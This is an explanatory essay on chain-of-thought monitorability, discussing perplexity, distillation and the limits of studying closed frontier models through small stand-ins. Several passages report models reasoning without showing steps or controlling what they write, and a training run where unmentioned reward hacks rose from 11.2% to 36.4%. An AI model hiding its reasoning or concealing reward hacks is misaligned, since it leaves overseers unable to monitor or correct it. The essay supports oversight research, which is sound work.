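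In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied how training changes monitorability, using two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing out its steps, and how well it can control what it writes. Models reasoned better without writing as the base model's perplexity fell, and some changes in architecture improved this ability further. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it writes.

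Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability $p_t$ to the token that actually comes next at position $t$, its perplexity over $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. The study therefore implies that better pretraining makes written reasoning less necessary. Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling up models will make them harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they describe both measures as imperfect.

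The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control appears to conflict with OpenAI's March result, in which more post-training was associated with less control. Both could be true, since post-training includes other methods and reinforcement learning may not always increase control. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* presents better monitorability as a spontaneous effect of RLVR. For now, a result from one small model wouldn't be enough to predict even the direction of the change in a frontier system.

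Direct tests would be better than either measure. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose one approach in *Monitoring Monitorability*: researchers change something about the task and check whether the model's reasoning reveals the effect. For example, they could add a hint to a question and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Outsiders could run this test on a small model and a closed system, provided the closed system shows its actual reasoning and not a summary.

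Raschka argues that stronger models need less space to reason because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hiding more. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to perform about as well, yet nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, its safety report on the model, that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that a looped architecture was the cause.

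### Would distillation make a better stand-in?

A researcher could try to make a small model more like a closed system by training it on that system's answers, a method called distillation. Distillation makes small models much stronger and can pass on features of the larger model's writing. A distilled model could therefore be a useful stand-in for the closed system when studying the style of worked answers, common mistakes or how users react to explanations.

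It would be a much worse stand-in for studying how the closed system learned. The usual distillation loss for a question $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\ln p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The teacher is the closed system and the student is the small model. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write the teacher's answers $y$, regardless of how the student produces them, so the student can match the teacher's text without sharing its internal mechanism. The student may also respond differently to more reinforcement learning.

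Closed systems may also hide their full reasoning from the student, and their answers may depend on search results or a calculator. If the teacher uses a tool for a calculation and reports only the result, the student learns to write the result without having the tool, which may teach it to guess. If the teacher can do several steps without writing them out, a 7B student that copies its short explanations may lack the capacity to do the same.

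A distilled student can match its teacher's score without being a good stand-in for it. If each answers 80% of questions correctly but their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so their results will match on only 68% of questions. Researchers should check whether the student fails on the same new questions as the teacher, and whether changes to the prompt affect both in the same way. They should also run these tests on the original small model to show how much of the similarity comes from distillation.

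### What developers can check

Developers can answer many of the questions that outsiders can't:

| Question about a closed system | Outside researchers | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the finished system show the effect? | Can test it with prompts | Can test it with prompts |
| Did reinforcement learning cause it? | Can't compare versions from before and after | Can compare them |
| Had the model seen the test questions? | Can look for indirect signs | Can search the training data |
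| Is the internal mechanism the same as in a 7B model? | Can't inspect it | Can inspect it |
| Does the best small-model method also win at scale? | Can't run the experiment | Can run it, at great cost |

Frontier companies evidently don't assume that results from small experiments will carry over to large models. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. It suggests that frontier companies spend heavily on experiments because they need to find out which ideas work at scale. Much of that spending would be unnecessary if small experiments were completely reliable.

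Developers also use stand-ins of their own. In a safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Vincent Cheng, Google analysed a small training run to learn what happens when training puts pressure on written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google could choose a run that resembled its production training and compare it with a suitable control, but an outsider who repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B would have to guess whether the set-up was similar to Google's.

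Some outsiders get more access than others; the UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models before their release. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This is valuable confirmation from outside the companies, but attributing the change to a particular stage of training would still require comparing versions of a model.

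What the public knows about closed frontier systems depends mostly on what developers decide to publish. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki released OpenAI's internal perplexity scores, despite the concern that they would show competitors where the company stood.

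The scores offer a rare view of pretraining at a closed developer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly despite being released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. That makes research on reasoning training more relevant to closed systems, even if the small models it uses are poor stand-ins for them. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

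Outsiders can't simply place Qwen2.5-7B on the same scale, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model splits it into tokens. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 2,600. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000, their perplexities are $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$ and $e^{2.6} \approx 13.5$. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would correct for the difference in tokens, but both models would still need to predict the same text, and OpenAI's test data is private.

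A developer could help more by repeating a published small-model experiment on its own base models. For example, it could train them with random rewards and report whether their scores rose, without revealing their size or training data. Outsiders would still have to trust the report, but they would no longer have to infer the result from Qwen and Llama.
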